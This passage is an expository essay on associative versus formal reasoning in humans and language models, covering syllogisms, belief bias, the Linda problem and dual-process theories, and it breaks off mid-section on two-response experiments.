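# Associative and Formal Reasoning in People and Language Models

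## What association and formal inference are

Association and formal inference are two ways of arriving at an answer. A person who answers by association goes by what resembles the things in the question, or by what usually goes along with them. A person who answers by formal inference applies explicit rules, one step at a time, to the statements given. Psychologists have long used the distinction to explain why people make the reasoning errors they do. Researchers now ask the same question about large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Here is a small argument that a reader can judge in either way:

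> All birds have lungs. All sparrows have lungs. Therefore, all sparrows are birds.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. The argument can seem valid because sparrows are birds, but if you replace "sparrows" with "cats", both premises are still true and the conclusion is false.

### Validity, plausibility and association

An argument like this one, with two premises and a conclusion about how three classes overlap, is a syllogism. It is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. Evans gives this standard definition for arguments in general in *Deductive Reasoning*. Validity depends only on form, which here is "all A are B; all C are B; therefore, all C are A". The letters are variables that can stand for any class, and putting "sparrows" in for C binds that variable. A rule of inference is a pattern over such variables. One valid rule goes from "all A are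 B" and "all C are A" to "all C are B", and applying it requires no knowledge of sparrows. The form of the sparrow argument is not a valid rule, and the counterexample with cats is enough to prove that.

Plausibility is how well a statement fits what one knows or believes about the world. An argument can be valid with an implausible conclusion, or invalid with a plausible one, so there are four combinations. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) sorts its test syllogisms in this way. With birds, the four look like this:

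| | Plausible conclusion | Implausible conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All birds have lungs. All sparrows are birds. So all sparrows have lungs. | All birds can fly. All penguins are birds. So all penguins can fly. |
| Invalid | All birds have lungs. All sparrows have lungs. So all sparrows are birds. | All birds have lungs. All cats have lungs. So all cats are birds. |

The questions "does it sound true?" and "does it follow?" lead to the same verdict on the valid argument about sparrows and on the invalid one about cats, so a correct verdict on either is no evidence of how someone reached it. The penguin argument and the invalid sparrow argument are useful because the two questions have different answers for them.

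A content effect is a change in accuracy when an argument's subject matter changes but its form stays the same. The best-known content effect is belief bias, the tendency to accept arguments more readily when the conclusion is believable. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term "content effect" more narrowly, to mean belief bias.

Association is harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationist Theories of Thought* calls two mental states associates if bringing one to mind will, other things being equal, activate the other. Such links come from contiguity, or occurring together, and from similarity. Each time two things occur together, the link between them strengthens, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationism in the Philosophy of Mind*. "Sparrow" calls up "bird" both because the words often appear together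 and because a sparrow looks much like a typical bird.

*The empirical case for two systems of reasoning* (Sloman, 1996) assigned association and rules to two separate mental systems. In a reply, *How Do We Tell an Association From a Rule?*, Gigerenzer and Regier (1996) objected that "associative" had come to cover too many different things, including anything statistical. They pointed out that a Bayesian network, a program that updates many probabilities at once, is statistical but explicitly follows the rules of probability. They suggested calling an inference associative if and only if shared features or closeness in time can account for it. This matters for language models because they are also statistical.

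### Structured representations

"All sparrows are birds" and "all birds are sparrows" use the same words, but only the first is true. A collection of linked ideas (sparrow, bird, all) cannot distinguish the two sentences. Applying a rule of inference requires a structured representation, which has parts that a process can pick out and a meaning that depends on how those parts are arranged.

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry on the language of thought hypothesis uses the example of "Louise called Abdel" and "Abdel called Louise". Each sentence has one role for the caller and another for the person called, and Abdel is the same Abdel in either role. The entry calls this role-filler independence, which variable binding requires. Some representations lack separable parts of this kind. In a picture of a red dog, the patch that shows the colour also shows the dog, so the colour can't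 be removed on its own the way "red" can be deleted from the phrase "a red dog".

Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) compares two imaginary machines that both get from "A and B" to "A". One machine writes expressions on a tape, and whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears, it writes P. Because P and Q are variables, the same operation extracts "(A or B or C)" from "(A or B or C) and (D or E or F)". The other machine is a network of nodes in which activity in a node labelled "A and B" causes activity in a node labelled "A". The "A and B" node has no part that means "A", and someone could relabel every node without changing what the network does. To handle a new pair of statements, the network would need a new node and a new link.

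Fodor and Pylyshyn took this as a reason to doubt that the mind is such a network at the level of thought. But they granted that a network can implement a tape-writing machine, with its neuron-like units serving as the hardware. So we can't tell whether a system performs formal inference just from knowing that it is a neural network.

### Following a rule and agreeing with one

Hahn and Chater (1998), in *Similarity and rules*, distinguish following a rule from behaving in a way that a rule merely describes. A motorist who stops at a red light because of what they know about traffic rules is following a rule. Newton's laws describe how planets move, but nothing in a planet represents those laws. Hahn and Chater argue that without this distinction, any regular behaviour would count as rule-based.

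The same problem comes up in testing language models. Zorro and BLiMP are two collections of grammar tests that pair a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) tried simple handwritten rules that looked at surface features of the words and ignored sentence structure. These rules scored 93.97% on Zorro and 84.35% on BLiMP. On Zorro's agreement tests they got at least 96% right, and the misses came from "feet" and "children", plurals without the final -s that the rules looked for. A high score on such a test can therefore come from a rule quite different from the intended one, and the errors reveal more about the rule than the correct answers do.

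Hahn and Chater propose distinguishing rule use from reasoning by similarity according to how stored knowledge is compared with a new case. Under the rule "if it barks and is furry, it is a dog", the condition either holds or fails, and the animal's size and colour don't matter. Reasoning by similarity compares the new animal with particular remembered animals, in all their detail, and the match can be better or worse. The same stored statement can be used either way. From "monkeys like bananas" one can conclude by rule that this monkey likes bananas, or guess by similarity that gorillas do. So finding a general statement stored in a system does not show that the system uses it as a rule.

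Hahn and Chater defend the distinction against the objection that it is empty because any rule can be treated as a kind of similarity. Let R be a rule that gives an output for every input, and define the distance between two inputs as D(x, y) = 0 if R(x) = R(y), and 1 if not. Judging a new case by its "nearest" neighbour then gives the same answer as the rule. Hahn and Chater reply that D is not a measure of similarity in any ordinary sense. Similarity comes in degrees and depends on shared properties. D has only two values, and it puts even very different inputs at distance zero if the rule gives them the same output.

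Researchers disagree about whether a system must represent a rule in order to follow it. Modus ponens, for example, is the rule that takes "if x then y" together with x and yields y. On Hahn and Chater's view, a system that has modus ponens built into its machinery but doesn't represent it is not following the rule. Fodor and Pylyshyn require only that the operations respond to the form of the expressions, and the rules behind them can stay implicit. This weaker condition seems to be the relevant one for deciding whether to trust a system's next answer. A pocket calculator has addition wired into its circuits, and it gets new sums right whether or not it also represents how addition works.

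### How a language model produces an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. CSET's *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction* describes this as the basic operation behind chatbots. Software then picks a token, usually one of the more probable ones, and adds it to the end of the text. The model runs again on the longer text for each new token in the answer.

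A forward pass is the computation that produces one token. The model first turns each token of the text into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then go through a fixed series of layers, typically dozens of them. In transformers, which include nearly all current language models, each layer has two steps. The first, attention, moves information from one position in the text to another. *Transformers* (Millière, 2025) describes it as selective focus on the relations between elements of a sequence. In the syllogism above, attention can bring information from the premise about sparrows to the place where the conclusion mentions them. In the second step, a small network transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. It then turns the scores into probabilities by raising the number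 e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results. If a prompt asks for a bare "valid" or "invalid", the answer depends on which of the two words gets the higher probability.

The model's weights, billions of numbers set during training, determine what the layers compute. In pre-training, a program runs the model on existing text, checks how much probability it gave to the actual next token, and slightly adjusts the weights to raise that probability. The text supplies the correct answers, so the process needs no human labels, as IEEE's *Large language models* notes. The training text can run to trillions of tokens. Developers then train the model further to answer questions and follow instructions.

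A language model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential computing steps it can perform in a single pass. Chain of thought loosens this limit by having the model write intermediate steps before its answer. Each token it writes becomes input to later passes, so a long derivation can be spread over many passes. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. OpenAI's o1 was an early example (LIMSWiki, *Large language model*).

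Delegation moves part of the problem out of the model. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "harness" for the code around a model that processes its output and calls external tools. If the model writes a program and the harness runs it, the computer executing the program applies the rules, though the model still has to write the right program.

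### Why training on text leaves the question open

Pre-training reinforces whatever raises the probability a model gives to the words people actually wrote. People write "sparrows are birds" far more often than "cats are birds", so a model can predict text fairly well by learning which words usually occur together. This is a good reason to suspect that any fluent answer relies on association.

But the training text also contains sums, proofs and computer programs, where the next token often depends on a rule. A network that computes the rule will predict such text better than one that relies on co-occurrence. Training adjusts the weights to improve prediction, whichever method achieves that, so knowing the training objective is not enough to determine which method a given model learned.

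The history of neural networks is a reason to be careful about judging them from first principles. *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) recounts that today's language models grew out of statistical networks rather than rule-based language technology, although influential critics had held that neural networks could never be suitable models of human cognition because they did not involve rules. Hahn and Chater classed the standard networks of the 1990s as neither rule-based nor similarity-based, because those networks did not match an input against anything stored. Applying that classification to transformers would need further argument, because attention compares parts of a text with one another.

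Direct tests give some support to the idea that models can learn rules. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) reports tasks resembling invented languages, in which every model showed some evidence of following every rule except the hardest. But the general dispute continues. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe one camp that credits the models with human-like capacities and another that sees shallow pattern matching.

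### Four tests

Psychologists first faced this problem when studying people. In *The case for rules in reasoning*, Smith, Langston and Nisbett (1992) proposed eight criteria for deciding whether people reason with abstract rules, and concluded that people use several such rules, including modus ponens. For language models, four questions are especially useful.

Changing irrelevant content tests whether a system reasons by form. Swapping sparrows for cats does not change the argument's form, so a system that goes by form should give the same verdict on both. Hahn and Chater describe the version of this test that psychologists use, in which an item falls under the intended rule but looks more like members of another category. If the answers follow the resemblance, the intended rule did not produce them, or not by itself. If the answers do not follow it, that is weaker evidence that the system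 used the rule. Such a result counts against one kind of similarity, but processes that are neither rule nor similarity could also explain it.

A system that called every argument invalid would pass that test perfectly, so we also need to test whether changing a relevant fact changes the answer. Reversing the premise "all birds have lungs" to "all things with lungs are birds" makes the argument about sparrows valid. The system's answer should therefore change, even though the topic and nearly all the words stay the same.

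Another question is whether accuracy holds up on unfamiliar and long problems. In one kind of experiment that Hahn and Chater discuss, people learn to press a button for longer when they see a larger shape. When shown a shape larger than any in training, they press for longer than they ever have, which they could not do by copying the most similar past case. Hahn and Chater count this as strong evidence against similarity as the explanation, but add that a trivial network with one input and one output could extrapolate in the same way without any rule.

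Length is harder to interpret. A rule can apply any number of times, but whoever applies it can make a mistake. If each step is right 99% of the time and one mistake makes the final answer wrong, the answer to a hundred-step problem is right only about 37% of the time (0.99 to the power of 100). We should therefore expect accuracy to fall somewhat as problems get longer, even for a system that follows the rule. A sudden collapse, or a decline much steeper than the single-step error rate predicts, needs another explanation.

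Finally, researchers can examine internal computations, since very different processes can give identical answers. With a language model, they can record every number in a forward pass. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* cites earlier studies that found that validity is linearly represented inside models, which means roughly that a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector indicates whether an argument is valid. That doesn't show that the model uses this information. To test whether it does, researchers can alter the numbers in the middle of a pass and see whether the answer changes.

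A model's written chain of thought cannot replace this kind of evidence. Hahn and Chater treat people's spoken accounts of their own reasoning as potentially valuable, but only where other measurements support them, because people sometimes report rules they did not follow. The steps a model writes down are also output and need the same checking.

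## The Linda problem and the claim of two reasoning systems

In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published a problem about a fictional woman named Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, worried about discrimination and social justice as a student, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Participants are asked whether it is more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. About 80% to 90% choose the feminist bank teller, according to Gigerenzer and Regier.

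Tversky and Kahneman counted that answer as an error because the probability that two things are both true can't be greater than the probability that one of them is. This is called the conjunction rule. Suppose 2,000 women fit Linda's description, 20 of them are bank tellers, and 15 of those 20 are active feminists. A woman who fits the description then has a 1% chance of being a bank teller and a 0.75% chance of being a feminist bank teller. Whatever the numbers, there can't be more feminist bank tellers than bank tellers, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. The two probabilities are equal if every bank teller who fits the description is a feminist. In symbols, with T for bank teller and F for feminist, P(T and F) = P(T) × P(F given T), and multiplying P(T) by a probability can't make it larger.

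Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people judge by similarity, a strategy they named the representativeness heuristic. Linda sounds like a feminist and not much like a bank teller, so adding "feminist" makes the option resemble her more. An extra detail can increase resemblance but can't increase probability. The problem therefore separates resemblance from probability, which usually favor the same answer, much as the penguin argument separates plausibility from validity.

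### Sloman's two systems

Some participants accept the conjunction rule after an experimenter explains it, yet their original answer still seems right to them. Sloman used this reaction as evidence in *The empirical case for two systems of reasoning*. He proposed that the mind has an associative system, which works on similarity and on what occurs close together in time, and a rule-based system, which works on symbolic structures with logical content and variables.

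Sloman described the associative system as reflexive and often concerned with concrete images, though it can also handle abstract concepts. It picks up the statistical structure of the world, roughly what tends to go with what. The rule-based system captures logical, hierarchical and causal structure. It is productive, meaning it can form endless new thoughts from a limited set of symbols, and systematic, meaning anyone who can think "Louise called Abdel" can also think "Abdel called Louise". Both systems can work on the same problem at once and reach different solutions. The rule-based system can suppress the associative one, but not completely.

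Sloman's test for the two systems is Criterion S, short for "simultaneous". A problem meets it if it causes people to believe two contradictory answers at once. Besides Linda, he gives the example of a whale, which people know is a mammal although it looks like a fish. The reasoning seems to be that a single process would weigh everything and produce one belief. If the rejected answer still feels right after a person has understood why it is wrong, a separate process must still be producing it.

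### Distinctions that don't line up

Gigerenzer and Regier replied that Sloman had merged several distinctions into one. He had linked his proposal to Smolensky's division between an intuitive processor and a conscious rule interpreter, to work on automatic and controlled processing, and to Freud's primary and secondary processes. Some of these distinctions are precise enough to test individually, but Gigerenzer and Regier thought that combining them removed that precision.

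One of the merged distinctions is between soft and hard constraints. An answer must satisfy a hard constraint, but other considerations can outweigh a soft one. Sloman assigned soft constraints to the associative system and hard ones to the rule-based system. Bayesian networks fit both sides, because they balance many soft constraints while explicitly following rules. So a theorist has to choose whether softness or rule-following distinguishes the two systems.

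Another distinction is between parallel and sequential processing. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton had distinguished inferences that a neural network makes by settling once into a stable state from those that require it to settle several times, with new variable bindings each time. Sloman classed the first kind as associative and the second as rule-based. But the correct answer to the Linda problem takes one application of one rule, so if the number of steps were the criterion, this standard example of rule-based reasoning would not qualify.

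The contrast between statistical and logical structure is also a problem. Sloman compared the associative system's predictions to those of "a sophisticated statistician", but a statistician does much more than notice similarity and closeness in time. Gigerenzer and Regier also pointed out that one can express representativeness as a likelihood, a standard quantity in probability theory. Here, that is the probability of the description given the job. Suppose the 20 bank tellers who fit Linda's description are among 200 bank tellers in total, and the 15 of them who are feminists are among 30 feminist bank tellers in total. Then 10% of all bank tellers fit the description, compared with 50% of feminist bank tellers. Someone who carefully compared these likelihoods would choose the feminist bank teller. They would have followed a formal rule but answered the wrong question, since the problem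 asks for the probability of the job given the description. The popular answer alone therefore doesn't prove that anyone used association.

### Other reasons for feeling torn

Another problem with Criterion S is that people can feel torn between two answers for reasons unrelated to having two systems. The wording of the Linda problem, for example, is ambiguous. Between 30% and 40% of participants seem to take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is a bank teller and *not* an active feminist, presumably because the other option mentions feminism. In the example above, they would be comparing 5 women with 15. About 18% seem to read the longer option as the probability that Linda is a feminist if she is a bank teller, so they would be comparing 1% with 75%. The popular answer is correct on either reading.

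It's unclear how much of the result this explains. If figures from separate studies can be added, about half of participants make one of the two misreadings, while at least 80% give the popular answer. Gigerenzer and Regier claim only that ambiguity partly explains the answer, and they acknowledge a 1986 study that looked for an effect of ambiguity and found none. Many, but not all, of the apparent errors are probably reasonable answers to a different question.

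People might also feel torn because two formal standards disagree. In the Wason selection task, four cards show A, D, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants decide which cards they must turn over to test the rule that if there is an A on one side, there is a 3 on the other. The usual correct answer is A and 7, because only an A paired with something other than 3 would break the rule. Around 10% of people choose those cards, according to Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*. Typical choices are A alone, or A and 3. Some participants accept the correction but still feel that their own choice was right, which meets Criterion S. However, Oaksford and Chater showed in 1994 that one can instead treat the task as a Bayesian problem of choosing the most informative cards, which gives different answers from propositional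 logic. A person who feels torn might therefore be responding to both standards, though the existence of such a calculation doesn't show that participants perform it.

Gigerenzer and Regier's other example is the three doors problem from a television game show. You choose door A, hoping for a prize. The host opens door C, which has a goat behind it, and offers you door B instead. If the host knows where the prize is and always opens a losing door that you didn't choose, switching wins two times in three. If the host opens one of the other doors at random and happens to reveal a goat, switching wins half the time. Many people find both answers convincing, and each is correct under its own assumptions, so a single system that follows rules could produce both.

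Hahn and Chater also note that even if Criterion S did establish that there are two systems, it would take independent evidence to show that one uses rules and the other uses similarity. A lingering pull also doesn't show that a person holds both beliefs at once, because people might switch back and forth between them.

### Can experiments tell similarity from rules?

Gigerenzer and Regier define association by shared features or closeness in time, regardless of whether constraints are soft or how many steps an inference takes. Their definition is much clearer than Sloman's cluster of properties. But it classifies an inference by what *could* account for it, which may not be what produced it.

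Hahn and Chater discuss an example from an experiment in which people sort imaginary animals. An animal is a "builder" if it has at least two of these three features: long legs, an angular body and spots. A person could apply this as a strict rule that each animal either satisfies or doesn't. Or they could compare each animal with a prototype, a summary of what builders are typically like, and accept any that is similar enough. A very simple neural network could add up the features and respond when the total passes a threshold, without using a stored rule or prototype. All three methods would sort every animal the same way. Under Gigerenzer and Regier's definition, even the person who applies the rule seems to count as an associative reasoner, because shared features account for all the answers.

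Hahn and Chater think such processes are still worth distinguishing, because they can differ in how a person learns them, how easily they change and how they cope with noise. But most of the usual experimental evidence is weaker than it looks. In artificial grammar experiments, for example, people memorise strings of letters that follow hidden rules and then judge new strings. They do a little better than chance even when the new strings use a different set of letters. This is weak evidence of rules, even though the old and new strings have no letters in common, because people may have stored the old strings in a more abstract form, such as "the first and last letters match", and compared patterns. Computer models that work by analogy do at least as well as people on this task without any rules.

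Errors may be more informative. Suppose someone learns that an item belongs to a category if it is "not red, or a triangle", and later misremembers this as "red, or not a triangle". They will then misclassify many kinds of items. Someone who relies on remembered examples and misremembers one should misclassify only items similar to it. Hahn and Chater suggested this test but knew of nobody who had tried it. The test wouldn't be conclusive either, because a person with a single faulty prototype could also make widespread errors.

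Overall, they think experiments can more easily refute a specific proposal about rules or similarity than establish its rival, because some processes use neither. They suggest that psychologists may have to test fully specified models rather than "rules" or "similarity" in general.

### Working memory as the dividing line

Sloman's is one of many dual-process theories, which hold that thinking is of two kinds. Evans and Stanovich defend the general idea but concede much of the criticism. They agree that the labels have multiplied and that the properties on the usual lists don't always occur together. They also gave up the popular names "System 1" and "System 2", partly because fast, intuitive thinking comes from many systems in the brain. They write of Type 1 and Type 2 processing instead, and separate the features that define each type from those that merely tend to accompany it:

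| | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defining features | Runs by itself once triggered; does not need working memory | Needs working memory; supports hypothetical thinking |
| Some common correlates | Fast, nonconscious, associative, biased | Slow, conscious, rule-based, correct |

Working memory is the limited capacity to hold information in mind while using it. Hypothetical thinking requires people to keep a supposition separate from their beliefs, an ability Stanovich calls cognitive decoupling. To judge the penguin argument, for example, you have to suppose that all birds can fly while knowing that some can't.

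"Associative" and "rule-based" are only correlates of Type 1 and Type 2 thinking here. A rule that someone has practised until it is automatic counts as Type 1, and Type 2 thinking can lead to a wrong answer. This makes the theory easier to defend, but it changes the question from whether a person used a formal rule to whether they used working memory. The speed of an answer therefore doesn't prove whether the person reached it by association or inference.

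Evans and Stanovich also disagree with Sloman about how the two types interact. In Sloman's account, which he kept in a 2007 paper with Aron Barbey, both run in parallel and compete. Evans and Stanovich object that the fast process would always have to wait for the slow one, and that working memory is too limited to use on every problem. They think Type 1 processing supplies a default answer and Type 2 processing sometimes intervenes, though evidence about how soon logical answers arise complicates this order. They therefore reject Sloman's view that conflict between the two types requires simultaneous contradictory beliefs, since someone who never questions the default may not have a second answer.

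They cite two experiments with the Linda problem that Wim De Neys published in 2006. In one, people who chose the feminist bank teller answered faster than those who chose the bank teller. In the other, participants had to remember additional information while they answered, and the share of correct answers fell sharply. Guessing under pressure doesn't easily explain this drop. When most people would otherwise answer incorrectly, as in the original studies, guessing between two options should raise the share of correct answers towards half. The result suggests that the popular answer is a default and that avoiding it takes working memory. It doesn't show that the default comes from similarity, because a quick reading of the ambiguous wording could produce the same answer.

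### The case for one system

Magda Osman argued in 2004 that a single system could explain the evidence for dual-process theories. In some of the studies Osman discussed, people used the conjunction rule more after being taught it. Osman concluded that they had replaced one kind of rule-based reasoning with another, without necessarily switching systems.

Kruglanski and Gigerenzer (2011) developed a general theory along these lines in *Intuitive and Deliberate Judgments Are Based on Common Principles*. They hold that all judgments apply rules of the form "if these cues are present, then make this judgment". Even a visual illusion can work this way. Dots shaded at the top look like hollows and dots shaded at the bottom look like bumps, because we see them as if they were lit from above. The same rule can also be intuitive for one person and deliberate for another. A ball player running to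 make a catch keeps the angle of gaze to the ball constant, usually without being able to explain this. Sailors learn to watch the angle to another boat deliberately, because a constant angle means the boats will collide.

On this theory, Criterion S reflects a conflict between rules that can apply at once within a single system. One rule supports the conclusion that the whale is a fish because it looks like one, and another supports the conclusion that it is a mammal because a biologist says so.

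Some experiments also support the theory. Many dual-process theories imply that people fall back on simple shortcuts when they are distracted and use statistical information when they can concentrate. Chun and Kruglanski tested this in 2006 with base rates, which measure how common something is in a population. When the researchers stated the base rates briefly, people used them even while distracted. When people had to work out the base rates from several subsamples, they used them only if they could concentrate. Other experiments found a similar pattern with a typical shortcut, trusting an expert. If one line of text described the expert's credentials, people relied on this shortcut mainly when their capacity or motivation was low, but if they had to read a long CV, they relied on it mainly when both were high. The effort required depended on how hard the rule was to apply in the particular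 case.

Evans and Stanovich answer that any process a computer could model can be described as following rules, so showing that intuition and deliberation both use rules can't settle whether they depend on the same mechanism. They add that the two kinds of answer involve different brain areas and correlate differently with intelligence. They also say that people can usually explain how they reached a correct answer but never cite a known bias as the reason for a wrong one.

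Another problem with the one-system argument is that it uses "rule" broadly. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer say they mean rules that people actually represent and follow, but they also count unconscious associations and comparisons with remembered examples. In that sense, going from "sparrow" to "bird" because the words often occur together is following a rule. This usage is compatible with Tversky and Kahneman's claim that people judge Linda by similarity, since it classes similarity as another kind of rule. The results on base rates and experts don't depend on the broad usage, though, and they are a good reason not to infer what kind of reasoning people used from how much effort it took.

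A recent experiment points the same way. In *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, Forst and Glöckner (2026) had 128 people choose between two stocks 60 times. Each time, participants saw whether four experts expected each stock to do well, and how often each expert had been right before. Forst and Glöckner told about half of the participants to decide quickly and intuitively, and the others to take their time and reflect. They then compared several models with people's choices, response times and confidence. Three were step-by-step rules, such as going with the most reliable expert who favours one stock over the other. Another was a network in which all the evidence and both options influence one another at the same time until one option wins.

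The network model fitted most people best in both groups. Reflection made people slower and brought their choices closer to the rational standard, but there was no sign that it shifted them to step-by-step rules. So people can deliberate, and choose better as a result, without reasoning by explicit rules. But the task involved weighing uncertain evidence, which suits this kind of network, so the result might not carry over to problems like Linda, where a single rule decides the answer.

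Psychologists still disagree about how many kinds of thinking there are. De Neys argued in *On Dual- and Single-Process Models of Thinking* (2021) that no good evidence settles the question, and that settling it would make no difference to psychologists. In 2023 he proposed a revised account of intuition and deliberation. Dunn (2023) responded that there was little reason to keep the distinction and suggested treating reasoning as a decision based on many cues. Melnikoff and Bargh (2023) went further, writing that the two systems do not exist.

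How many reasoning systems a person has doesn't determine whether a particular answer followed a rule. Someone with only one system could still apply the conjunction rule to the Linda problem, and someone with two could get a similar problem right by association alone. If the longer option were that Linda is a bank teller who campaigns for nuclear power, it would resemble her less than "bank teller" does, so choosing by resemblance would give the correct answer.

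## Belief against logic in human syllogisms

The Linda problem always sets resemblance against the rule, so it can't show how much each contributes to people's answers. Measuring that requires varying the two independently, which Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) did with syllogisms in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*. Researchers have since given language models the same four kinds of argument. Most of the students in the 1983 experiments read short passages on topics such as police dogs or smoking, then decided whether a conclusion followed. The table gives an example of each kind of argument, in slightly simplified wording, and the percentage of answers that accepted the conclusion.

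| Kind | Example | Experiment 1 (24 students) | Experiment 2 (64) | Experiment 3 (32) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. So some addictive things are not cigarettes. | 92% | 86% | 91% |
| Valid, unbelievable | No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. So some cigarettes are not addictive. | 46% | 62% | 53% |
| Invalid, believable | No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. So some addictive things are not cigarettes. | 92% | 66% | 67% |
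| Invalid, unbelievable | No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. So some cigarettes are not addictive. | 8% | 13% | 6% |

The valid arguments have the form "no A are B; some C are B; so some C are not A". The invalid ones have premises of the same form but conclude that "some A are not C", which doesn't follow. If some cigarettes were cheap and the only addictive things were expensive cigarettes, both premises of the third argument would be true, but its conclusion would be false because every addictive thing would be a cigarette.

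Logic and belief both affected which arguments the students accepted. In the second experiment, the largest, validity raised acceptance by 20 percentage points when the conclusion was believable (from 66% to 86%) and by 49 points when it was unbelievable (from 13% to 62%). Believability raised acceptance by 24 points for valid arguments and by 53 points for invalid ones. Each factor therefore had a larger effect when the other favoured rejection. This interaction was clear in the first two experiments but fell just short of statistical significance in the third.

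Evans and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations. People often misread "all A are B" as "all B are A", but these arguments contain only "no" and "some" premises, which stay true when reversed. Students who saw the premises without a passage did about as well as those who read them in one. The effect of logic could also have come from a surface cue, because "some" went with the same term in the premises and the conclusion of the valid arguments but not of the invalid ones. The third experiment included arguments where this cue didn't help, and students did equally well on them.

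Students who thought aloud mentioned a premise before the conclusion about a quarter of the time, which suggests that they were then reasoning forwards from the premises. In these cases they rejected 30% of the valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, compared with 70% when they mentioned only the conclusion. They still accepted 54% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions, so belief bias was weaker but did not disappear. The students also did not divide into those who were consistently logical and those who were not. Each student in the third experiment judged two valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, and those who accepted one were hardly more likely than the rest to accept the other.

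### Why belief matters more for invalid arguments

The interaction has two main explanations, which Newstead, Pollard and colleagues call selective scrutiny and misinterpreted necessity in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*. Under selective scrutiny, people accept a believable conclusion without checking it and look at the logic only if the conclusion is unbelievable. Under misinterpreted necessity, people misunderstand what it means for a conclusion to follow. The premises of the invalid arguments neither prove nor contradict the conclusion, so people may think they are free to go by belief.

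The thinking-aloud records are evidence against selective scrutiny. If it were correct, students who started from the conclusion should have gone on to the premises much more often when they found the conclusion unbelievable, but 31% did so, compared with 27% when they found it believable. *Belief-Logic Conflict Resolution in Syllogistic Reasoning* argues from inspection times that people process belief and logic in parallel, then need extra time if the two disagree. Another possibility is that the materials were unbalanced. People rated the believable conclusions close to the top of a seven-point scale, but the unbelievable ones only about a point below the middle, so belief may have influenced people more towards acceptance than towards rejection.

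In 2010 Chad Dube, Caren Rotello and Evan Heit questioned whether belief and logic really interact in these judgments. They argued that belief bias is only a response bias, meaning that a believable conclusion makes people more willing to answer "valid" but no worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones. If they are right, the apparent interference with reasoning comes from comparing percentages of "valid" answers.

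Belief bias can be reasonable in ordinary life. A valid argument with a false conclusion must have a false premise, so an unbelievable conclusion is a good reason to doubt the premises. Participants in these experiments have to set that doubt aside and assume the premises are true. Evans (2015), in *Uncertain deduction*, came to think that this task has little in common with everyday reasoning, and that high error rates are unsurprising in people without special training.

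### Does slow reasoning correct a fast answer?

In the standard account of belief bias, which applies the view of Evans and Stanovich, people's fast default is the answer that fits their beliefs, and slow reasoning sometimes corrects it. As with the Linda problem, occupying people's working memory should then make them worse at problems where belief and logic conflict. It shouldn't affect their performance when belief and logic agree, because the fast answer is already correct.

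De Neys (2006), in *Dual Processing in Reasoning*, tested this on 308 psychology students. Each judged eight syllogisms. Four were conflict problems, such as "All mammals can walk; whales are mammals; so whales can walk", which is valid but has an unbelievable conclusion. In the other four, belief and logic agreed. Before each problem, two groups of students saw a grid of dots for 0.85 seconds and had to reproduce it after answering. One group's grid had four scattered dots, which are hard to remember, and the other's had three dots in a row, which are easy. A third group had nothing to remember.

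As predicted, a harder memory task lowered performance on the conflict problems but not on the others. De Neys had also measured each student's working memory. Under the heavy load, scores on conflict problems fell by 13% for the third of students with the most capacity, 16% for the middle third and 22% for the third with the least. These drops did not differ significantly from one another, but the drop in the lowest third counts against the idea that people with little working memory rely entirely on belief, since the memory task would then not have affected their scores.

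De Neys concluded that the load interfered with resolving the conflict, not with understanding the premises, since poor understanding should have hurt performance on every problem. But someone who loses track of the premises and falls back on belief will still be right whenever belief and logic agree, so the conclusion doesn't quite follow. The experiment shows that correct answers to conflict problems often take working memory. Because people answered only once, it can't show that they first thought of the belief-based answer and then corrected it.

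Evidence from time limits is mixed. Evans and Curtis-Holmes found in 2005 that people made more errors when they had only two seconds to answer. However, Shubert, Ferreira and colleagues (2021) cite a 2009 study in which showing problems for less time did not increase belief bias, and a 2017 study suggesting that extra time can make belief-based answers more common. Thompson (2018) points out that people can answer in line with logic and probability even under a very tight deadline. Handley and colleagues reported in 2011 that validity affected people's answers even when they were asked only whether a conclusion was believable. Participants were slower and made more errors when validity and believability conflicted.

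### Answering the same problem twice

The two-response method tests the order of events more directly. Participants give the first answer that comes to mind, then see the problem again and take as long as they like to give a final answer. If the standard account is right, people whose final answer to a conflict problem is correct should usually have answered it incorrectly at first.

Bago and De Neys (2017), in *Fast logic?*, ran four experiments of this kind with a total of 419 people. The first experiment told people to answer quickly. The second gave them three seconds for the first answer, about as long as another group had needed just to read the question and click on an option. In the third, people had to remember a pattern of four dots while giving their first answer, and the fourth combined the dots with the deadline. Everyone judged syllogisms and solved base-rate problems. In one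 of these problems, a group contains 995 engineers and 5 boxers, and people decide whether a member described as strong is more likely to be an engineer or a boxer. The description fits the stereotype of a boxer, but Bago and De Neys counted "engineer" as correct because the group has far more engineers.

Averaged over the four experiments, answers to the conflict problems changed as follows:

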